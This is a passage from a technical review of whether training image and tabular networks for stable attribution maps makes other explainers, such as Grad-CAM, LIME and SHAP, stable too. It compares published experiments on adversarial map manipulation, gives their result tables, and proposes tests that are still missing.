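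Ivankay and colleagues trained ART networks on MNIST and found a top-k intersection for IG of 52 percent, against 43 percent for normal training. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 48 and 43 percent. They attribute the small gains to black pixels, which fill most of these images and add nothing to the alignment. On MNIST the attack can brighten a black pixel by up to 30 percent of the full range, and IG multiplies that brightness by an average gradient that ART has hardly constrained. On the reduced ImageNet, where few pixels are black, the intersection rose from 8 percent with normal training to 92 percent with ART, although adversarial training also reached 81 percent.

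An auditor therefore cannot assume that transfer measured on one kind of image will hold on another, even with the same training method and pair of explainers.

### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Wang et al., Chen et al. and Singh et al. each ran a separate attack on each held-out explainer, and Ivankay et al. appear to have done the same for the saliency map. These results therefore avoid the main weakness of indirect perturbations.

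The searches varied widely in effort. Ivankay and colleagues used 7 steps with three restarts, and Wang and colleagues used 50 steps. On most datasets, Chen and colleagues used 100 steps, ran the attack three times on every image and kept the worst result. None matched the 300 steps of the original attack. A short search can make any network look more stable than it is, and this error can be larger for a stability-trained network if training has made the search harder without making the map more stable.

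Measured stability depends heavily on the attack. Singh and colleagues attacked the IG maps of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images again, this time pushing each map towards that of another image. ART's top-k intersection was 70.6 percent, compared with 92.9 percent in the main results. The score for adversarial training fell further, from 69.0 to 31.8 percent. ART's lead therefore grew, but 92.9 percent is not a worst-case figure.

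Explainers that use random samples, such as SmoothGrad and GradSHAP, are harder to judge. The noise makes it difficult for an attacker to tell which changes to the image help, so a direct attack may be weaker than it would be against a saliency map and make these explainers look more stable than they are. The noise also makes their maps differ between runs without any attack, which makes them look less stable than they are.

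### Why GradSHAP is no test of SHAP

Singh and colleagues' GradSHAP result doesn't show that ART stabilises SHAP, although they cite Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper for GradSHAP. GradSHAP uses slopes along lines to the baselines, while sampling-based SHAP uses outputs at masked inputs. On the two-feature function constructed in the discussion of guarantees, GradSHAP with the single baseline $(0,0)$ and no added noise would match IG and barely change, while the SHAP scores jump.

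GradSHAP is still a useful held-out explainer within the gradient family. It takes gradients along lines from the input to many other images, at mixtures of two pictures that ART never searched during training. This may be why ART's advantage over adversarial training shrinks from 24 points on IG to 3 on GradSHAP. But if the experiment used few random draws per map, two GradSHAP maps of the same unperturbed image would already differ in many of their top pixels. Both networks might then be close to the highest score the sampling allows, which would hide a real difference between them. Running GradSHAP twice on each clean image would measure that limit.

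### Shrinking gradients and concentrating scores

Training can also reduce some stability penalties without making a network's explanations more consistent. Joo, Jeong and colleagues show this in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2023) for penalties on the distance between the gradients at two nearby inputs. Training can shrink that distance by scaling down the last layer's weights, but this doesn't change the heat map, because software rescales the scores before drawing them. In one of their two-layer example networks, the gradients at two neighbouring points moved closer together mainly because both became short, and they still pointed in very different directions.

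This loophole does not explain the gains in the tables above, since cosine distance and top-k intersection ignore scale. It does show why a low training penalty is poor evidence of stability. Joo and colleagues derive a bound on the cosine distance between neighbouring gradients that makes the condition explicit. For a small step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction $u$,

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2} \ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon\,\|H\|_F + O(\varepsilon^2)}{\|\nabla f(x+\varepsilon u)\|},$$

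where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients and $\|H\|_F$ measures the overall size of the Hessian at $x$. Reducing the curvature helps only if the gradient does not shrink along with it.

They therefore penalise both the angle and the distance between gradients. They do this at random neighbours instead of the worst ones, which saves a lot of computation. They keep the distance term because an angle penalty alone would allow the gradient to keep its direction throughout the training neighbourhood, fade towards the edge and reverse just outside it. A saliency map would then remain stable under every attack inside the neighbourhood, while SmoothGrad, whose noise reaches further, could still be unstable. ART's alignment penalty also ignores gradient length, so SmoothGrad would be a good test for it.

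Joo and colleagues tested their networks on the saliency map and three related explainers, and report much more robust explanations than recent competing methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, with little loss of accuracy. Input×Gradient multiplies the saliency map by the image. Because a small perturbation hardly changes the pixel values, testing this explainer is nearly the same as testing the saliency map, which the training targeted. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation are stronger tests because they change how signals travel backwards through the network, so stable input gradients don't guarantee stable maps for either of them.

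Training can also change the shape of the map. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, add two penalties to adversarial training, both computed from IG. One pushes the scores for the correct class to concentrate on a few pixels and those for the most likely wrong class to spread evenly over the image. The other penalises changes in a pixel's score, giving more weight to changes that reinforce the original score the larger that score was. They report gains of roughly 3 to 9 percent over earlier methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, flowers and traffic signs. They chose IG partly to allow a fair comparison with those methods, so this main result concerns the explanation method used in training, not transfer to other methods.

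The concentration penalty could raise top-k intersection by widening the gap in scores between the top pixels and the rest, without making the function smoother. That would help someone who looks only at the brightest spots of an IG map. But a saliency or SmoothGrad map of the same network may not have such wide gaps, so its top pixels could change as easily as before.

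## Does the stability reach Grad-CAM?

Penalising gradients seems to make Grad-CAM maps harder to manipulate, but the maps remain far from stable. Adversarial training, which involves no explainer, works much better. Most of the evidence comes from *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026), which compares nine defences on CIFAR-10 photographs.

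Grad-CAM is a hard test of whether the stability transfers because it uses inner activations, which could shift a great deal without affecting the output, as the pair of cancelling channels showed.

### How the experiment attacked and measured the maps

Hahnemann and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 networks normally and then fine-tuned each one with every defence. In ResNet-20, as in the pooled design discussed earlier, Grad-CAM's weights are constant if it uses the logit's slope, so an attacker can change the map only by changing the activations.

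The main attack was designed to turn the heat map into a bright square without changing the prediction. It changed each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels out of 255 and ran for 500 steps. The experimenters tuned its step size, and the balance between its two goals, separately for every defended network. The attack needed many steps because the map kept getting closer to the square for at least 200, whereas an attack on the prediction levelled off early. Another variant also changed the prediction. When it maximised the classification loss, it produced the square for only 22.6 percent of images on undefended networks, which would have made an ordinary network look fairly stable. Targeting the most likely wrong class instead raised this to 99.3 percent.

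Three of their measures matter most here, all based on the mean squared difference between two maps:

- The fooling rate is the share of images whose perturbed map comes within 0.084 of the square. Seven people judged which sample maps looked like the square, and their answers determined this threshold.
- Vulnerability is the difference between a network's maps before and after the perturbation, so it comes closest to stability as defined here.
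- Fidelity is the difference between the defended network's maps of clean images and the original network's. Despite the name, lower is better. It guards against a network that gets stable maps by drawing much the same map for every image.

The nine defences fall into three groups. PGD-AT, TRADES and MART are forms of adversarial training and ignore explanations. ATEX and CRC are penalties built for gradient-type maps. X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES, X-MART and a rewritten RAR penalise changes in the Grad-CAM map. For the last four, the table shows the networks trained against the square attack. The vulnerability column comes from a second attack, which left the prediction unchanged and moved the map as far as possible from the original.

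| Training | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, square attack | Vulnerability, untargeted attack | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0.329 | 0 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.021 | 0.044 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.017 | 0.047 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.098 | 0.050 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.202 | 0.099 |
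| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| RAR, rewritten | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.235 | 0.093 |

The attack does not always preserve the prediction, because it pushes each image towards its correct class and so corrects some of the network's mistakes. PGD-AT's networks classified 76.1 percent of the clean images correctly but 95.9 percent of the perturbed ones. The prediction therefore changed for about a fifth of the images, and for those a change in the map was legitimate. This makes the less accurate networks look somewhat worse than they are, so it cannot explain the good results of adversarial training.

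### What the gradient penalties did for Grad-CAM

CRC is the penalty that Joo and colleagues place on the angle and distance between neighbouring input gradients. ATEX works on outputs, but gradients determine where it compares them. From a training image $x$ it takes a short random step along the smoothed gradient to a point $x_i$, and from there a random step at right angles to a point $x_p$. It then minimises

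$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(x) + \lambda \sum d\big(f(x_p),\, f_0(x_i)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the original network and $d$ measures the difference between outputs. If the function were flat in the sideways directions, the second step would not change the output. ATEX therefore penalises the bending of the surface of equal output, which is where Dombrowski and colleagues located the fragility of gradient maps.

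These two methods test transfer only if the experiment kept their original objectives, because refitting them with Grad-CAM maps would make Grad-CAM the trained explainer. It seems much more likely that the experiment kept the original objectives. Noppel's thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), has a chapter based on this paper. In it, he writes CRC's loss with input gradients and describes ATEX's steps in terms of the smoothed gradient. Hahnemann and colleagues also took the penalty weights for both methods from Joo and colleagues' paper, although they ran new searches for every method they adapted to Grad-CAM. Weights chosen for input gradients would make little sense for a penalty on Grad-CAM maps, which have a different scale.

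The evidence isn't conclusive, because the paper describes CRC as comparing "explanations" in general and the thesis's formula for ATEX uses a general symbol for an explanation. The code would settle the question, and Noppel says it will become public once a venue accepts the paper.

Under the original objectives, the stability transfers partly to Grad-CAM. Hahnemann and colleagues count both ATEX and CRC as ineffective, which is fair from a defender's point of view, since an attack that works on a third of all images is still a serious problem. But the attacks fooled the undefended networks almost every time, and both methods reduced that considerably. Against the untargeted attack, ATEX lowered vulnerability by 70 percent and CRC by 47 percent. On the undefended networks, this attack tended to invert the maps, with an average correlation of −0.47 between the maps before and after. The correlation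 was 0.22 with CRC and 0.48 with ATEX, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the three forms of adversarial training.

The fooling rate overstates this transfer, because many of the maps that did not count as fooled were close to the threshold of 0.084. CRC's perturbed maps were on average 0.094 from the square, while PGD-AT's were 0.193 away. The maps' correlation with the square was 0.95 without a defence, 0.45 with CRC, 0.42 with ATEX and about zero with adversarial training. An attacker could therefore still move the maps of ATEX and CRC networks a good way towards the target.

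It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from stable gradients. Joo and colleagues tested a three-layer network with random noise of up to 16 grey levels. The average cosine similarity of saliency maps was 0.760 with normal training, 0.771 with ATEX and 0.895 with CRC. ATEX barely stabilised the gradient, yet it protected Grad-CAM better than CRC did. If Grad-CAM's stability came only from the input gradient, we would expect CRC to protect it better.

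There are at least two other explanations for that order. The first is that CRC's borrowed settings may not have suited the network. Accuracy fell by almost 15 points with CRC on ResNet-20, whereas Joo and colleagues lost one point with CRC on a ResNet-18 and the same dataset. CRC's clean Grad-CAM maps also had an average correlation of only 0.34 with the original maps, compared with 0.76 for ATEX. The fooling rate varied widely between the three CRC networks, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

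Second, something other than the penalty may have helped both methods. The networks were fine-tuned for 200 epochs with a softplus setting of $\beta = 3$, a much smoother activation than ReLU. If they kept softplus during the test, it could account for part of the gain. The comparison does not include a network fine-tuned in the same way but without the penalty, which would show how large that part is.

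### Why adversarial training did better

The three forms of adversarial training, PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, reduced the fooling rate to between 0.1 and 0.3 percent, which the paper rounds to zero. They also had the lowest vulnerability of all nine defences. They train on perturbations that change the prediction, and their losses don't include heat maps. PGD-AT is the standard form. TRADES instead minimises the classification loss on the clean image plus a penalty on the difference between the outputs for the clean and perturbed images. MART gives this kind of penalty more weight on images where the network is unsure of the correct class.

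The maps became stable without losing their content. The clean maps of these networks had average correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 with those of the original networks, about the same as for ATEX. However, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points from the original networks' levels, which were all at least 91.57 percent.

Hahnemann and colleagues leave open why adversarial training protects Grad-CAM so well. The training loss does not require this protection, because a perturbation that only moves activation from one cell of a feature map to another changes neither the map's average nor the prediction. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training stabilises the prediction by making the convolutional layers less sensitive to small perturbations in general. This would also keep activations in place when moving them would not affect the prediction. Measuring how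 far the last convolutional layer's activations move under attack, before and after adversarial training, would test this directly.

If this explanation is right, the cancelling channels that rule out a theoretical guarantee are rare in practice, at least in small networks trained this way. Gradient penalties would then help Grad-CAM only as far as they stabilise the inner layers, which they do not directly constrain.

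### Training on Grad-CAM maps themselves

The failure of RAR in the table is easy to misread. It does not show that training for stable integrated gradients fails to protect Grad-CAM, because this version of RAR never computes integrated gradients. Hahnemann and colleagues replaced them with a direct comparison of Grad-CAM maps:

$$\ell(\tilde{x}) + \lambda\,\|A(\tilde{x}) - A(x)\|^2,$$

where $A$ is the Grad-CAM map and $\tilde{x}$ the perturbed image. In this form it is closer to AdvAAT, the method of Ivankay and colleagues that also penalises a change in the map at a perturbed image, than to the original RAR. The trained explainer and the tested explainer are the same, and the network still failed.

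Whether such a penalty worked depended mostly on which perturbations were used in training. The next table gives the fooling rate under the square attack for networks trained on six kinds of perturbation.

| Perturbations in training | X-PGD-AT | X-TRADES | X-MART | RAR, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prediction, ignore the map | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Change the prediction, keep the map | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
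| Change the prediction, aim at the square | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Change the prediction, change the map | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Keep the prediction, aim at the square | 99.9% | 0.2% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| Keep the prediction, change the map | 99.2% | 2.9% | 32.5% | 98.6% |

Strangely, three of the four methods did far worse when trained on the attack later used to test them than when trained on perturbations that change the prediction. RAR's networks were fooled on 98.3 percent of images after training on the square attack, but on only 0.2 percent after training on the prediction-changing perturbations, which do not target the map.

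The classification loss may explain this result. A perturbation that keeps the prediction pushes the image towards its correct class, so $\ell(\tilde{x})$ is already small and the training no longer works as adversarial training. Under an ordinary attack on the prediction, the RAR networks trained on the square attack classified 8.5 percent of images correctly, compared with 40.9 percent for those trained on prediction attacks. Without the effect of adversarial training, the penalty on the map did not provide the stability.

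Two further results suggest that the map penalty contributed little even where the networks did well. In the second row, the training perturbations were designed to leave the map unchanged, so there was very little change to penalise, yet the maps still became extremely stable. In the first row, X-PGD-AT and RAR produced almost identical networks, although X-PGD-AT gave its map penalty four times the weight and compared the perturbed map with the original network's map instead of the current network's. Both had a clean accuracy of 69.6 percent, and their accuracies under attack were 41.0 and 40.9 percent. We would expect this if ordinary adversarial training accounted for nearly all of the result in both.

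RAR's failure also shows how a stability measure can mislead. Under the square attack, vulnerability was 0.163 for the undefended networks and 0.079 for the RAR networks trained on that attack. By this measure the maps moved half as much, yet the attack still produced the square almost every time. The clean maps had changed as well. They were 0.093 from the original network's clean maps, while the forged maps were 0.142 from those originals. By the law of cosines, the clean maps had moved a fraction

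$$\frac{0.093 + 0.142 - 0.079}{2 \times 0.142} \approx 0.55$$

of the way from the original maps towards the forged ones. Training had narrowed the gap partly by making the maps of ordinary images look more like the forgery.

X-TRADES is the exception that shows a penalty on Grad-CAM maps can work. Its loss is

$$\ell(x) + \lambda_p\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big) + \lambda_1\|A(x) - A_0(x)\|^2 + \lambda_2\|A(x) - A(\tilde{x})\|^2,$$

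where KL measures the difference between the two sets of class probabilities and $A_0$ is the original network's map. After training on the square attack, its networks had a fooling rate of 0.2 percent at 88.1 percent accuracy, the best combination in the experiment. They were not adversarially robust. An attack on the prediction left 9.6 percent of images correctly classified, only slightly more than the 4.9 percent for the undefended networks. Adversarial robustness therefore cannot account for this result.

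Unlike the rewritten RAR, X-TRADES classifies the clean image, penalises any change in the output, and holds the clean maps close to the originals, which should prevent the drift towards the square seen with RAR. Its search selected a weight of 8 for the difference between clean and perturbed maps, twice RAR's weight. No experiment tests these changes separately. The X-TRADES networks were also somewhat weaker against attacks they had not trained on. When an attack changed the prediction and pushed the map as far away as possible, their vulnerability was 0.068, compared with 0.021 to 0.029 for adversarial training and 0.337 without a defence.

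Training on maps is also slow. With 200 attack steps, an epoch of X-TRADES took about six times as long as one of TRADES. ATEX was slower still, because the experimenters could not spread its sampling over two graphics cards.

### What "transferability" means in these experiments

Hahnemann and colleagues report that their defences "transfer", but they mean between attacks, not between explainers. One test varies the attacker's goal, as in the second table above. The other varies the target map. They trained networks against an attack that lights up the left half of the heat map and tested them with one that lights up the right half, and vice versa. The fooling rate never exceeded 1 percent.

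This is useful to a defender, who cannot know in advance which map an attacker will want. It does not help an auditor who uses a different explainer, because every map in both tests is a Grad-CAM map. The insensitivity to the target is also less surprising because the attacks in the second test changed the prediction as well as the map, and training on prediction-changing perturbations protected Grad-CAM even when they had no target map.

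### A hint from locating birds

Another comparison between gradients and class activation maps comes from the ART networks of Singh and colleagues, though it concerns the maps' quality, not their stability. The task was to locate birds in photographs from the CUB-200 dataset, using networks trained only on the species, without the birds' positions. Software fits a box around the bright part of the attribution map, and the score reflects how well this box matches the bird.

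On a ResNet-50, ART raised the score of the input-gradient map from 50.2 to 82.65. ART pushes the gradient to resemble the image, so the gradient map would be expected to cover more of the bird afterwards. But the class activation map (CAM), which comes from the last convolutional layer and matches Grad-CAM up to scaling on such a network, became no better at finding the bird. Its score went from 60.37 to 58.87. One explainer's maps can therefore change a lot while another's seem about as useful as before.

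This doesn't show whether ART makes CAM maps more stable. The score depends on where the bright region lies in an unperturbed photograph, and a well-placed region may still be easy to move. Singh and colleagues show a GradCAM++ map of a bird that takes on a prescribed pattern after an imperceptible perturbation, while the ResNet-50 still classifies the species correctly. Running the same attack on an ART network and a normally trained one would compare their stability directly.

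### The missing crossed tests

The attacks described earlier on networks trained with RAR, ART, SSR and AAT covered only gradient maps. The closest test here of whether stability carries over from gradients to Grad-CAM is therefore on the ATEX and CRC networks, but neither method trains on integrated gradients. A supplier who has trained for stable integrated gradients cannot cite the Grad-CAM results for RAR, because that experiment changed the explainer in the training loss.

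The reverse test would take a network trained for stable Grad-CAM maps and attack its saliency maps or integrated gradients. The X-TRADES networks trained on the square attack would suit this test because their Grad-CAM maps are stable, their accuracy is close to that of the originals, and they have so little adversarial robustness that it could hardly explain a gain in another explainer's stability. Hahnemann and colleagues attacked only Grad-CAM and left other explainers to future work because their experiments had already taken about 16,320 GPU hours. Attacking the input gradients of these few existing networks would take only a small fraction of that time.

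## Does it reach LIME and SHAP, which never look at gradients?

No published experiment appears to test this directly. A direct test would train one network for stable integrated gradients (IG) or input gradients and another normally, then perturb the inputs and compare how much each network's LIME or sampling-based SHAP maps change. Papers on stability training mostly study gradient-based methods. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021), for example, distinguishes explainers that perturb the input from those that use gradients, and aims to stabilise only the gradient-based ones. Singh and colleagues tested GradSHAP rather than sampling-based SHAP, and Khan and colleagues also used a gradient-based approximation of SHAP on their neural networks.

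The nearest thing to a direct test is a small comparison in an appendix. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed a network, SENN, that outputs a coefficient for each feature along with its prediction. A penalty during training keeps these coefficients close to the network's actual gradient, which makes them more stable. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, later applied LIME to SENN networks trained on breast cancer data. Their measure of stability is

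$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\|A(x) - A(x')\|^2,$$

where $x'$ is a random neighbour of $x$ and lower is better. LIME scored 0.00075 on SENN, while SENN's own coefficients scored 0.0021. LIME's explanations were therefore at least as steady as the ones the training had targeted. But the comparison has no normally trained network, so we can't tell whether the training helped LIME at all. It also uses random neighbours instead of an attack.

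A proper attack on LIME or SHAP would be quite easy to run. If the attacker fixes the masks (and, for LIME, the patches), each score is a weighted sum of the network's outputs at masked inputs. The attacker can then use first derivatives to work out how to change the score. ReLU networks have useful first derivatives, so the attacker doesn't need the softplus copy that attacks on gradient maps rely on.

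### Three reasons a LIME or SHAP map can move

If a slight perturbation to an image changes its LIME map, the network may be behaving differently around the new image, which stability training should prevent. But the change may also come from LIME's random sampling, or from the network's behaviour on masked images that look nothing like its training data.

LIME draws new masks every time it runs, so *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls it unstable by design. *S-LIME* (2021) keeps adding samples until a statistical test indicates that repeated runs should agree. SHAP's sampling error can be small. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) found an average difference of about 1 percent between SHAP values over 100 runs on the same MNIST digit. However, even small errors can reorder pixels with nearly equal scores.

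Repeated runs on an unchanged input make it possible to subtract this noise. Let $a$ be the average squared distance between two runs on the original input, $b$ the same for two runs on the perturbed input, and $c$ the average squared distance between a run on one and a run on the other. If every run uses fresh masks, the random errors are independent, and the squared movement caused by the perturbation is

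$$c - \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

Here is an invented example with a normal network and two stability-trained ones, where $a = b$ for each network:

| | Normal | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs on the same input | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| One run on the original, one on the perturbed input | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Movement caused by the perturbation | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

The movement caused by the perturbation fell by 75 percent in network A and not at all in network B, where only LIME's noise fell. An auditor who looked only at the middle row would wrongly conclude that network B had improved more, by 40 percent compared with 30 percent for network A. A result like network B's could easily occur in practice, because training that makes a network more linear also makes LIME less noisy. If the network's output is nearly linear in the masks, almost any selection of masks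 gives the same coefficients.

This subtraction doesn't work for top-k intersection, but the overlap between repeated runs on the same input gives a practical ceiling. With few features, the auditor can compute exact SHAP values instead of sampling. For ten features and a fixed baseline, this takes only 1,024 masked inputs.

**Unfamiliar masked inputs.** In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show how much the value used to fill in masked pixels can matter. They looked for small sets of pixels that were enough for an image network to recognise an ibex. With several common fill-in values, the network still classified the image as "ibex" although the remaining pixels included no part of the animal. No single value worked best across networks and datasets. Their method switches off the activations that belong to the masked region instead of replacing its pixels.

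To find out whether unfamiliar masked images cause a jump in SHAP, an auditor can sort the changes in output by how much of the image each mask keeps. The function has changed close to the data if the jump comes from nearly complete images, whereas a jump from nearly empty ones means the network's output is erratic far from the data. The auditor can also repeat the test with other fill-in values.

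More realistic fill-in values don't necessarily make SHAP more stable. As their bounds had suggested, Lin and colleagues found in a logistic regression experiment that Shapley values changed more when the missing features were drawn from their distribution given the remaining features than when they came from a fixed baseline or the overall data.

LIME has another weakness on tabular data that no training can fix. It can sort each feature into bins before fitting its linear model. Khan and colleagues point out that two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge may then get completely different explanations, however smooth the network is.

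### Training a network that LIME can describe

The strongest positive evidence for LIME comes from a method that doesn't use gradients as its target. Plumb and colleagues call it ExpO. For each training input $x$, it draws random points $x_1, \dots, x_m$ nearby, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there, and penalises whatever the linear model fails to explain:

$$\ell(x) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \big(f(x_j) - \beta\cdot x_j\big)^2, \qquad \beta = \text{the least-squares fit}.$$

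The penalty concerns how well a linear explanation fits, but it should also make explanations more stable. If one linear model describes the network well across a region, neighbouring inputs in that region should get similar explanations.

LIME is almost the same as the explainer used in training here, since both fit a linear model to nearby outputs. MAPLE also fits linear models, but it is a better held-out test because it uses an ensemble of decision trees to learn which data points count as neighbours. The table shows the stability measure $S$ for LIME and MAPLE on regression datasets, averaged over 20 trials.

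| Data | LIME, normal | LIME, ExpO | MAPLE, normal | MAPLE, ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| autompgs | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.0017 |
| communities | 0.022 | 0.005 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| day | 0.00015 | 0.000004 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000004 |
| housing | 0.0047 | 0.0012 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| music | 0.011 | 0.0023 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| red wine | 0.0013 | 0.00007 | 0.0043 | 0.0009 |
| MSD (song release years) | 0.037 | 0.0017 | – | – |

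ExpO lowered LIME's score by 74 to 97 percent, and MAPLE's by 33 to 89 percent on every dataset except "day". Prediction errors stayed about the same or fell. In a classification task on hospital deaths, LIME's score fell by 82 percent and MAPLE's by 62 percent, without a loss of accuracy.

Since $S$ is a raw distance, smaller coefficients could have produced some of this gain. The paper prints five pairs of LIME explanations for the housing data, which allow a rough check. With ExpO, the squared length of the coefficient vector fell by about a fifth on average, while $S$ fell by 74 percent on that dataset, so shrinkage explains only a small part of the gain there. Sampling noise is harder to rule out, because ExpO makes networks more linear, as with network B. Running LIME a few times on unchanged inputs would show how much of its improvement comes from reduced sampling noise.

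These results show that training can stabilise LIME's explanations of a neural network, and that some of the gain carries over to another explainer that uses only outputs. They don't show that a penalty on gradients would have the same effect. ExpO fits its linear models to points spread widely around each input, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. A penalty on gradients within a small attack region puts much less pressure on the network to be linear at that distance.

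Plumb and colleagues also tested the other direction, on MNIST digits, using a variant of ExpO that penalised changes in the network's output between an image and its random neighbours. The $S$ of the saliency map fell from 6.94 to 0.0008 with no loss of accuracy. Unlike the housing result, this drop could be largely due to shrinkage, because smaller slopes directly lower the penalty. Comparing the maps' directions would show whether it is.

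Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, has had mixed results. Lin and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made Shapley values move less under perturbation, both for small networks on wine data and for convolutional networks on MNIST. This held for every fill-in method they tried. Plumb and colleagues also tested a penalty on squared weights, and on their wine data LIME's $S$ rose from 0.0013 to 0.0021. $S$ improved substantially on only one of their six datasets. The two experiments measured different explainers and may have used penalties of very different strength, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But evidently we can't assume that a result for SHAP also holds for LIME.

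### Training explainers to agree

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained on gradients and then looked at LIME and SHAP. They measured whether explainers agree with each other on the same input, not whether any of them stays stable when the input changes, so their experiment doesn't show whether stability carries over to LIME and SHAP.

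Their loss rewards correlation between the input gradient $A_1$ and integrated gradients $A_2$:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(x) - \lambda\big[\mu\,s(A_1,A_2) + (1-\mu)\,p(A_1,A_2)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the rank correlation and $p$ is the Pearson correlation. The published formula has a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement. They trained small networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each, and used $\lambda = 0.5$ for the main results.

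On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two trained explainers ranked in the same order rose from 87 to 96 percent. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the loss does not include, it rose from 56 to 79 percent. Unrelated rankings would agree on half of all pairs, so the 56 percent in the normal network was barely above chance. Agreement between LIME and SHAP also rose on all three datasets as $\lambda$ increased. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points at $\lambda = 0.5$.

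Two explainers can agree and still be unstable. In the earlier example $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the input gradient equals the IG map at both of the nearby inputs, but both maps flip from one input to the other. Two stable explainers can also disagree. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1,5)$, the gradient is $(3,1)$ and the SHAP scores with baseline $(0,0)$ are $(3,5)$, so they rank the features in opposite orders, although neither changes much under a small shift.

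Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how well a linear function fits the network's output on planes through three random data points. Both their training and strong weight decay improved the fit, but weight decay barely improved agreement between explanation methods. The linear example may explain why, since gradients and SHAP can disagree even when the network is linear.

The better linear fit is more relevant to transfer than the agreement is. The planes run between real data points, often far from any one of them, and LIME and SHAP also evaluate the network far from the original input. Training on gradients therefore seems to have changed the function in regions that LIME and SHAP use. That makes some transfer plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether the maps changed less when an input was perturbed.

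Agreement also doesn't guarantee better explanations. The experimenters added random features with no predictive value and counted how often one appeared among the five highest scores. This became rarer for both LIME and SHAP on the electricity data, but on the housing data the rate for SHAP rose from 8.7 to 20.4 percent.

These networks would be good candidates for a direct test. They have only six or seven features, so computing exact SHAP values with a fixed baseline takes just 64 or 128 masked inputs. An experimenter could therefore perturb the inputs and measure how much the SHAP values change, without sampling noise.

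### Correcting a network through one explainer

Related work uses explanations to stop networks from relying on the wrong features. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalise the input gradient on features that a person has marked as irrelevant. Does the correction also appear in LIME or SHAP explanations?

The effect doesn't have to reach LIME or SHAP. The earlier function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ has zero gradient at $x = 2$, so the penalty there is also zero. But replacing $x$ with a baseline of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so SHAP gives the feature a score of 1. The network still relies on the feature even though the gradient there is zero. If LIME does show the correction, that is evidence that training changed more than the slope at the data, but it doesn't measure stability. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) also warns that gradients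 have major limitations as a training target, especially for constraints that are hard to express through individual input features.

*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME explanations to guide training. The method flags a feature if LIME gives it a high score that a reference network does not support, if its gradient is large, or if its LIME score varies a lot across perturbed samples. It then masks the flagged features, penalises their gradients and adds adversarial training, and repeats the process with new LIME explanations. Because the method combines these three interventions, a gain in LIME's stability would not show that the gradient penalty caused it. Part of the variation that flags a feature may also be LIME's own sampling noise.

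### How much room there is for improvement

We can only detect transfer to an explainer that was unstable under normal training. On the "day" dataset, MAPLE's $S$ was already 0.0000003 before ExpO was applied, because the data are almost linear. ExpO left it practically unchanged but cut LIME's $S$ by 97 percent. Someone who had tested only MAPLE might have concluded that the training doesn't transfer, when MAPLE had almost no instability to remove.

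LIME and SHAP usually have more room to become stable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found that they had much lower robustness scores on average than DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network, when all three were applied to the same neural networks. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) likewise notes that perturbation-based explainers give less consistent results in practice than gradient methods, even where the two are theoretically equivalent on average. Sampling noise could account for part of both findings.

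In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered sentences with changes such as typos, deleted words and synonyms, and checked whether the highest-scoring word stayed the same. On 180 cases with the language model BERT, the top word changed 74.4 percent of the time with LIME and 58.9 percent with leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and measures the drop in confidence. Leave-one-out uses no random samples, so sampling noise can't explain its 58.9 percent. LIME's extra 15.5 points could come from sampling noise or from its masks, which remove several words at once. Running LIME twice on the unchanged sentences would help distinguish the two.

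Some of these changes are not faults in the explanation, because deleting words sometimes removes the top word and another word has to take its place.

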